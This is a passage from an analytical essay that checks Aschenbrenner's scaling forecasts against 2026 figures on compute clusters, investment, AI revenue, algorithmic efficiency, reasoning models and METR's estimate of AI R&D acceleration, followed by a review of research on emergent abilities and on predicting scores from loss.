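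People can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect AGI within a few decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a much larger survey of AI researchers from 2023. Their median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey from the year before. The review also found that different definitions of AGI explain only part of the disagreement, and that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

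## Whether the inputs to scaling have grown as forecast

People who draw different conclusions about AGI from the same data can still check whether the inputs to scaling have grown. Aschenbrenner gave numbers and dates for most of these inputs, so his forecasts are a good test of the first step in the inference from scaling laws to AGI.

### Clusters, investment and revenue

In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a later chapter of his essay, Aschenbrenner started from the cluster that finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It had the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. He projected that clusters would grow tenfold every two years, reaching a million H100-equivalents in 2026, ten million in 2028 and a hundred million in 2030. The 2030 cluster would cost over $1 trillion and use more than a fifth of US electricity production.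 He expected total investment in AI to double every year.

| | Forecast for 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster | 1 million H100-equivalents | 1.5 million |
| Power of the largest cluster | 1 gigawatt | almost 1 gigawatt |
| Growth in training compute | 3.2-fold a year | fivefold a year since 2020 |
| Annual investment | $500 billion | $700–770 billion, largest cloud companies only |
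| Highest AI revenue of any company, annualised | $100 billion by mid-year | $81 billion at the end of October |

Three reviewers had graded the forecasts by mid-2026. The first, in June 2025, concluded that the estimates had mostly held up, with revenue the weakest. The second, in March 2026, called revenue the clearest miss because, even by the most generous count, no company took in more than $60 billion a year. The third, two years after the essay appeared, judged three predictions to be on track, including those on effective compute and investment. That reviewer rejected the prediction that freely available models would fall far behind, and left open whether AI would do a researcher's work by 2027. The third reviewer took the verdict on effective compute from the first, so the grades are not fully independent.

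In the June 2025 audit, the largest clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, compared with 300,000 on the forecast trend. That gap has since closed. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.3 million on Aschenbrenner's trend line for November 2026. At his 2024 prices, about $50,000 per H100-equivalent including buildings and power, Colossus 2 would have cost $75 billion. Chips have since become cheaper for the same performance, so it probably cost less, but still tens of billions, as he forecast.

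However, Colossus 2 does not have to be used for just one training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that its owner, xAI, agreed to rent part of it to Anthropic. The next step also looks slightly late, because Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, compared with five million if the trend held. But Aschenbrenner may have underestimated what such clusters can do. Using newer data, Epoch AI found that a data centre of the size expected for about 2028 could train a model roughly ten times larger than he had calculated.

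Investment has exceeded the forecast. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected $770 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027. These totals include some spending on things other than AI, but they also exclude all smaller investors.

The verdict on revenue now needs revising. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $81 billion on that date. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's had passed $40 billion by August. Aschenbrenner had reasoned that a company earning $10 billion in early 2025 and doubling every six months would reach $100 billion in mid-2026. But a tenfold increase at that rate takes twenty months, which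 moves the date to autumn 2026, when Anthropic came within a fifth of $100 billion. He had also expected an established giant such as Google or Microsoft to reach that figure first.

Revenue growth has sped up as well. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. This pace may not last. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, reports that Anthropic warned in a filing that its growth may slow sharply.

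### Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, faster than the 0.5 Aschenbrenner forecast. It also estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is 12 to 60 times as much compute as GPT-4 used, an increase of 1.1 to 1.8 orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner's trend implied an increase of about 1.2 by then. He thought an increase of two orders of magnitude over GPT-4 was very likely by the end of 2027, which would take a model trained with 1.6 to 8 times as much compute as Grok 4. A company may already have trained such a model. One outside guess is that Anthropic's Mythos used 10^27 operations, but Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025.

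Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to check. The June 2025 audit put its growth at about 0.55 orders of magnitude a year, close to Aschenbrenner's 0.5. The auditor multiplied together published savings from better training algorithms, better data selection and mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Cautious figures gave a 3.5-fold saving since GPT-4, and optimistic ones a tenfold saving. But the auditor spread the savings over fifteen months, although GPT-4 had been out for twenty-seven. Over the correct period, the rate is between 0.24 and 0.44, so even the optimistic estimate is below the forecast. One reader also objected that researchers often announce large savings from new training algorithms that few developers adopt.

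In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured such savings by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, starting with GPT-2's, and a public text dataset. They then trained small models using combinations of recipes and datasets from different years, with up to 10^19 operations per model. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

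Better data saved much more compute than better model recipes. At 10^19 operations, improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold, and improvements in recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The two gains were largely independent, since separate effects for data and recipes, added together, accounted for 88 percent of the variation in scores. The combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, or 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, of which recipes contributed less than 0.1. The combined rate is roughly half of Aschenbrenner's.

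The 2019 dataset held about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, dataset builders could use scrapes of the whole web and train a separate program to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

These results are hard to extrapolate to large models. The experiments used one four-hundredth of GPT-2's training compute and one fifty-millionth of Grok 4's. Small models have limited capacity, so they benefit from carefully chosen text, while large models may learn more from a bigger collection of lower average quality. Patel and Han also think that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible. Without them, large runs become unstable, run out of memory or take too long, and experiments on small models cannot measure that benefit.

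The study still matters for Aschenbrenner's sum because he counted efficiency gains separately from the risk of a text shortage. If much of the efficiency came from finding and filtering text, a shortage would also slow the efficiency gains. Patel and Han did not test whether computer-generated text can make up for the shortage, but they saw no particular reason to think it can't.

Small experiments also understate the benefit of scale-dependent algorithms, which save little compute in small runs and much more in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts reduces the compute needed 1.1-fold at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25, or by 0.04 and 0.6 orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner's table lists physical compute and algorithms in separate rows, but in this example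 the gain from the algorithm depends on the amount of physical compute.

Davidson gives another made-up case that shows the size of the overlap. A company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the new algorithms seem to cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. At the 2025 scale, however, they cut it by a factor of only 2.5. Effective compute rises by one order of magnitude. The larger run accounts for 0.48 of that, and the new algorithms would have supplied 0.40 at the 2025 scale. The remaining 0.12 comes from increasing both together.

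Davidson thinks the overlap is small if companies compare their algorithms every few months, as they probably do. It can be much larger in estimates that span a decade, like those Aschenbrenner used. If growth in compute slows, some algorithmic progress will slow too.

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Since late 2024, much of the progress has come from training models to reason rather than from pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capability index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason this way. That yearly gap of 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because developers have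 put their best work into reasoning models. But DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used reinforcement learning alone to raise one model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

Reasoning models use extra compute in training, where reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts, and again in answering questions, where the finished model generates thousands of tokens of working for each hard one. Developers are building capacity for running these models as well as training them. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

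Part of this progress may be a one-off. Suppose a developer spends 1 percent of its training compute on reinforcement learning, then raises the share to 50 percent over two years while its total compute grows fivefold each year. Compute for reinforcement learning grows 1,250-fold, or about 35-fold a year. After that, it can grow only slightly faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of how long a software task models can complete, predicts on this basis that growth in task length will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. Task length was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

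Aschenbrenner can fairly count the rise of reasoning models as a success, since reinforcement learning and longer thinking were both part of what he meant by unhobbling, but this success gives less support to the inference from scaling laws. Neither Kaplan's nor Hoffmann's formula would have predicted that DeepSeek's model would more than quadruple its score while its pretraining stayed the same. If reinforcement learning accounts for much of the progress, then unhobbling, which Aschenbrenner could not measure, contributed more than the part of his argument that he could.

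The word "unhobbling" also implies that the ability was already there. If so, gains from reinforcement learning should stop once developers have drawn out all the ability a model gained in pretraining, and further progress would again depend on larger pretraining runs. If reinforcement learning adds new ability, as Amodei's claim that it scales like pretraining suggests, forecasters need a separate scaling curve for it, with its own limits. The mathematical proofs of 2026 fit the second reading better, since nobody had written them down for a model to learn. But the ability to find them may have been latent, and no published experiment on the largest models distinguishes latent ability from new ability.

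### AI doing an AI researcher's work

The best evidence on Aschenbrenner's central forecast, an automated AI researcher by 2027, comes from METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to interview about fifteen employees and examine internal data on benchmarks, training compute and the use of AI, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

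METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain.

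Across all developers, the index shows progress only 1.4 times as fast. METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence on AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but it added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck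 that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to take the most important judgements on trust. Those judgements are somewhat more credible because METR is independent and because, as Mowshowitz reports, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

A doubling of progress implies a much larger effect on each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the growth of effective compute. But finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight,

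rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

so the effect of labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. The easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, which brings Cotra's estimate to about 10. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12.

Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, started from the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, under standard economic assumptions and if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The range from 2 to 12 is very wide, but even a factor of 2 would be a large change in how the work gets done.

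None of these numbers measures whether a model can replace a researcher. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, output would rise tenfold, and Anthropic would still need every kind of researcher it has now. The remaining 10% may include choosing which problems to work on and noticing when a result is wrong. Both are hard to turn into the well-specified tasks that METR's estimate covers.

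The forecast is therefore still open, as the mid-2026 reviewer judged, but it now looks considerably more likely. That reviewer objected that nobody had shown AI doing research from start to finish without help. According to Mowshowitz, if the trend in Anthropic's internal data continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. This is also a straight-line extrapolation, but over a much shorter period than the one Aschenbrenner made in 2024. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress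 rather than what it had observed in current models.

### What each further gain costs

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "scaling paradox" for the fact that AI has improved very quickly even though the scaling laws describe very poor returns. This was possible because developers have increased their inputs exponentially. Steady yearly improvement can therefore hide a steep rise in the inputs needed for each step.

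Epoch AI estimates that compute for leading training runs grows fivefold a year. The cost of a run grows more slowly, 3.5-fold a year, because chips get cheaper for the same performance. At these rates, a tenfold increase in compute takes about seventeen months and costs about six times as much as the tenfold increase before it. Three tenfold increases multiply the cost of a run by about 200, and for a model like Chinchilla each one lowers the loss by only about 4 percent. If spending stopped growing, another tenfold increase would have to come from cheaper chips, which would take nearly six years if performance per dollar kept improving at the current 49 percent a year.

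Scaling can pay off financially even when it reduces a model's loss only slightly. Altman claimed, without measuring it, that the value of each step grows faster than its cost, and Anthropic's accounts are now some evidence for this. The company's annualised revenue rose ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, while its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, according to Epoch AI. But one company's best year is a weak basis for a general rule, and Anthropic has bet heavily that its growth will continue. EconoTimes reports that the company has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year, more than the company now earns.

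Electricity has not yet stopped the build-out. Aschenbrenner thought it would be the tightest constraint but that natural gas could relieve it, since about 1,200 new wells would supply a 100-gigawatt cluster. Developers have since turned to gas. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Meta ordered ten gas plants for its Hyperion data centre, which it plans to expand to 7.5 gigawatts, and that over 250 gigawatts of new gas capacity were in development in the US. That capacity still has to be built, and Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre itself takes about two years to build, so companies have to commit to a cluster long before they know how good the previous generation of models will be.

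In 2025, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors, limited the supply of AI chips more than the processors themselves did, according to Epoch AI. Aschenbrenner had predicted this too. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Supply is still short of demand. The price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, even as chips became cheaper relative to their performance.

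Developers have also been getting more compute out of their chips by training for longer, but they cannot do this indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the length of leading training runs grows 1.4-fold a year and will reach about nine months by around 2027. Beyond that length, developers would gain more by waiting for better chips and methods than by starting sooner. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers used more chips to compensate. The slower rate would still be slightly above the one Aschenbrenner assumed.

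OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world's, partly because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 15 to 20 percent of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, a 20 percent share becomes 40 percent in two and a half years and 80 percent in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

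Keeping up fourfold growth at that point would require total investment to rise about 2.7-fold every year, even if chips kept improving at their current rate. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. Annual investment of $1 trillion is already almost 1 percent of world output and takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies that pay for it. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. It does not expect progress to stop suddenly, since companies could keep adding chips and finding better methods on a flat budget.

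Better methods might make up for some of the lost growth in compute, especially if AI does more of the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold research back. A shortage could still hold it back later, and algorithms whose benefits depend on scale would become less valuable once training runs stopped growing.

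Existing wealth can pay for most of the growth in inputs until about 2030. After that, the forecast of continued growth depends on AI already doing a large share of the world's work, because only then could revenue from AI be large enough to fund the next systems. Someone who is trying to find out whether we are on the path to AGI cannot take that revenue for granted, even if Aschenbrenner is right that "if we are truly on the path to AGI, the returns will be there".

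## Whether lower loss predicts new abilities

More compute and better algorithms bring AGI closer only if the lower loss they produce comes with new abilities. Researchers have studied that link mostly by giving the same tests to related models of different sizes, and their conclusions depend a good deal on how they score the tests.

### Abilities that smaller models lacked

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. On a chart of test scores against training compute, such an ability appears as a flat line at the level of random guessing, followed by a steep rise. Their examples include these:

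| Ability | Model family | Training compute where it appeared | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 13 billion |
| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 | 68 billion |
| Beating chance on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
| Answering truthfully where people often hold false beliefs | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 | 280 billion |
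| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 540 billion |

The last example is a test called Word in Context. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance on it when they saw a single worked example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3's design or its training on next-token prediction was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same kind as GPT-3, later beat chance without that change, so more scale was enough to fix the problem.

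The size at which an ability appears can vary between models. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice as large, scored close to chance. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be the reason. They also warned that some abilities may never emerge, especially on tasks far from anything in the training data, and that others may emerge but level off too low to be useful. Even the largest models they examined scored no better than chance on dozens of the more than 200 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests contributed by many researchers.

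### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers, while the models themselves were improving smoothly.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long, and a model gets credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent, it gets credit with probability p^10.

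| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle column falls steadily, while the last one stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. The loss on each token is −ln p, so the chance of a perfect ten-token answer is e^(−10 × loss). When the loss on those tokens falls from 0.22 to 0.01, that chance rises from 11 to 90 percent.

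Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model in the top row answers about one question in a thousand correctly, so on a 100-question test it will most likely score zero and seem to lack the ability altogether.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. The ability to produce the longer answers seemed to appear suddenly when they counted perfect answers, but performance improved steadily with size when they counted wrong tokens in the same answers. They then generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest model gave perfect answers more often than chance.

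They also examined the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench. More than 92 percent of them appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives a point for choosing the right option. Finally, they produced similar jumps in networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks' accuracy on single digits rose smoothly with size, but an ability seemed to appear suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole set of digits right.

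Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues make a narrower claim. They write that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that their argument applies to some of the abilities reported so far.

### What the scoring argument leaves open

People usually need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong line, for example, may not run. The change from 11 to 90 percent therefore makes a useless tool useful, even if the model's accuracy on each token improved gradually. An AI that does a researcher's job would have to get many things right together, so its usefulness could also rise abruptly.

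The scoring argument makes such a rise easier to foresee. If researchers know how p changes with size, they can calculate when perfect answers will become common. But they first need a test for the ability and results from smaller models, scored finely enough to detect partial success.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks with apparent jumps, they measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it was already falling in models that still scored at chance. They accepted that strict scoring can hide gradual progress, but they could not use the loss to explain why scores rose when they did or to predict the model size at which they would rise. They also noted that many of the jumps occurred on multiple-choice tests, where a model picks one option and cannot be partly right.

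Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too. A model that gives the right option a probability of 24 percent may pick a wrong one, and at 26 percent it may pick the right one. That explains a sudden change on one question. But the score on a whole test would jump only if the model crossed the threshold on many questions at about the same model size, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why that would happen.

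Loss can also fall smoothly while a model makes real jumps in ability. Michaud and colleagues hypothesize that text prediction consists of many separate skills, which networks learn one after another. If so, a model can't do a task that needs several of these skills until it has learned them all. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.5. The average loss falls by only 0.00045, far too little to see on a scaling curve. Thousands of these small drops at different times would add up to a smooth curve.

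The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related idea from Huang and colleagues, who link emergence to competition inside the network between circuits that memorise and circuits that generalise. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought the Stanford work had not fully refuted the idea of emergence. The best evidence that they were right comes from an experiment that measured progress by loss instead of model size.

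### Loss thresholds

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and ran the same twelve tests on every copy. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on different amounts of text.

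Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, regardless of their size or how long they had trained. This was not guaranteed, because two models could reach the same average loss by being good at different things. The pattern also held, except early in one model's training, in published results for Meta's LLaMA models, which had different training data and a slightly different design.

Scores on eight of the tests, including general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four they did not move at first. These were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of maths word problems in each language. Models of all three sizes stayed at the level of guessing until their loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues write the pattern as

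score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η is the threshold, f rises as the loss falls, and 0 stands for the score of a random guesser. Since loss depends on size when the amount of data is fixed, a threshold in loss produces a threshold in size, which is what Wei and colleagues had observed.

Du and colleagues then tested the Stanford explanation by scoring the two exams with measures that have no built-in threshold. One was the probability the model gave to the correct option, which stayed flat until the loss fell to 2.2, as the ordinary score did.

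The other metric was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had used it to make jumps in LaMDA's performance disappear. In Du's experiment it improved before the threshold, but got no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options 25 percent. A model that puts all its confidence in one option at random averages 1.5. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by spreading its probability evenly, without learning any answers, so a smooth Brier curve on its own is weak evidence that an ability is growing smoothly.

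This is good evidence that some thresholds are more than an effect of scoring, at least on multiple-choice exams. It is less clear how widely the result applies, because all the models shared one basic design. The figure of 2.2 also holds only for that mixture of text and that way of splitting it into tokens, so nobody can use it to infer what another company's model can do from its loss. Du and colleagues don't know why four such different tests share a threshold, and suggest only that these tests are harder than the other eight. They found the threshold by training past it, and they caution that larger models may not cross any new ones.

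### A ceiling in knowledge tasks

If some abilities appear only past a threshold, scores that stay flat as models grow can look like a permanent limit. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) reports flat scores from tests of two families of openly available models, OPT with 125 million to 30 billion parameters and Pythia with 70 million to 6.9 billion. On 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, accuracy stayed between 19 and 20 percent at every size, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, while the loss on the answers fell by 31 percent. Arithmetic scores rose from 2.4 to 31 percent over the same range.

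Marín concludes that scaling these models beyond one or two billion parameters adds almost nothing on knowledge tasks, and that the models learn to give wrong answers with confidence. The first conclusion fits the data for these families. The second is doubtful, because the loss on the correct answers fell from 3.1 to 2.1, which means that the larger models gave those answers more probability. If the answer is a single letter, a model that spread its probability evenly over the four options would have a loss of 1.39, so even the largest models did worse than that. They may have been learning to spread their probability more evenly, like the models in Du's experiment before the threshold.

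The results also seem noisy. In a separate experiment in the paper, two of the OPT models scored 50 and 44 percent on MMLU before Marín altered them. Those scores are hard to reconcile with a flat 20 percent and suggest a very small sample.

The result does not extend to frontier systems. The largest model had 30 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues found that models start to beat chance on MMLU at between 70 and 280 billion parameters, or with 3 to 5 × 10^23 operations. The ceiling Marín describes is probably the flat part of a curve that rises at larger scales. Marín ran the experiments in January 2024, notes that current models are much more complex, and leaves open whether the pattern holds for GPT-4 or Claude. Since then, models have gone from failing high-school mathematics questions to proving new theorems. The study is still a useful warning, because anyone who looked only at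 these models' falling loss would have wrongly expected better scores.

### Forecasting scores on known tests

A developer with a test and smaller models' scores on it might hope to forecast a larger model's score. OpenAI made an early attempt to do this from compute in its 2023 report on GPT-4, and Aschenbrenner cited the report's results on programming problems. Other researchers found that the relation between compute and scores was often noisy, and many researchers now try to predict scores from loss instead.

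Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often that works. They took the results of an earlier study that had trained many models and given them 46 well-known tests. In the best case, scores follow a simple formula,

y = a·e^(cx) + b

where y is the score, x is the model's error on text held back from training, and a, b and c are constants fitted to each test. Only 18 of the 46 tests, or 39 percent, came close to this. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

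Seemingly minor choices could also reverse a conclusion. To compare models trained on different data, researchers must measure their loss on the same text. When that text was C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on a dataset called RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 on a test of answering questions in conversation. The order reversed when the text was computer code. In another comparison, scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one research group's models but followed a clean curve in another's. The second group used different model designs and a different number of answer choices.

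The 39 percent figure comes from one set of models and tests, so it is not a general rate at which abilities follow scaling laws. Some of the failures also come from weak experiments. One test seemed to have no trend in a study whose models covered too narrow a range of loss, but a study with a wider range found one. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better methods may solve many of these problems. For now, forecasters have to check whether performance on each test follows a simple curve.

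Forecasts can be improved by using more than the average loss. Two models with the same average can have very different errors on particular tokens, and these differences may indicate what each model can do. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast a model's later test scores from its scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 separate tokens. They trained the network on records of 144 training runs, covering 66 tests and models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters.

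Given the first fifth of a new training run, the network forecast the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve to the average loss, was off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true later loss. The network also picked the better of competing models 76.6 percent of the time, and it worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters and on a design that was not in its training data.

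Hu and colleagues also built two other versions of their network, one that used only past test scores and one that used past scores and the average loss, which is the number that scaling laws predict. The version without the loss made better forecasts on eight of the ten main tests. This is a problem for anyone who wants to predict abilities from a loss curve.

The method forecasts only a short way ahead. Between the one-fifth mark and the end of a training run, the compute used to train a model grows fivefold, which is about the increase leading developers make in a year. The method can forecast scores on tests it wasn't trained on, but it still requires the model's early scores on those tests.

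### Equal loss on the same data

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* suggests that average loss leaves out too much information, while Du's experiment found that models with equal loss have nearly equal abilities. The findings differ partly because Du kept the training data the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) state this condition explicitly in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They adopt a principle from earlier work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size, design or length of training.

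They illustrate it with models of 4 to 268 million parameters on six multiple-choice tests. On each test, the scores of models of different sizes and designs fall along one curve, with some noise. The curves differ widely between tests. Scores may climb steadily on one test and stay flat or even dip on another. The data determine the curve for each ability, and a model's position on it depends on its loss.

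This is very useful to engineers. Someone comparing two designs can train both on the same data and choose the one that reaches a given loss with less compute. Whatever abilities come with that loss will then take less compute to reach, so the engineer doesn't need to know which ones will appear. Lourie and colleagues compared two arrangements of a transformer's layers this way and, with experiments that used little compute, reached the answer that the field had taken years to settle on.

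Someone forecasting AGI needs to know that, and the principle doesn't help. The principle also requires developers to hold training data fixed, which is hard to do outside an experiment. Patel and Han found that most of the efficiency gains in their small-scale tests came from better data, so developers who want better models have a strong reason to change their data. Reinforcement learning also changes a model's abilities, and none of these studies of pretraining loss covers it.

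The same experiments also suggest that some studies may report erratic scaling because they tried too few combinations of training settings on small models. These settings include how large each adjustment to the model should be, and small models are very sensitive to them. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 or 16 combinations at each model size, they could see no scaling law. The law appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. Even with good tuning, though, separate fits to small models diverged when extended beyond the data, as the two versions of the Chinchilla law did.

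### Improvement, known tests and new abilities

People who call scaling predictable may mean that models will get better overall, that a model will reach a certain score on an existing test, or that it will gain a particular ability no model has had before. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

There is good evidence that lower loss brings general improvement. In Du's experiment, scores on all twelve tests rose once the loss was low enough. Hu and colleagues note that scores averaged over many subjects follow smooth curves, even though scores on individual tests do not. There are exceptions, such as tests on which larger models do worse, but a developer who lowers the loss on good data can reasonably expect a more capable model.

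A successful forecast of a model's score on a known test requires that smaller models show measurable progress on the test, that the training data stay similar, and that the forecast not extrapolate too far. Under these conditions, errors of a few percentage points are realistic. If smaller models still score at chance level, their results provide no trend to extrapolate.

Nobody has shown how to predict which new ability will come next, or at what loss. Du and colleagues found the threshold only once their models had crossed it. Before that, their models' MMLU scores would have looked the same whether the threshold was at a loss of 2.2, at 1.8, or did not exist. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt, though a long record of new abilities is some reason to expect more.

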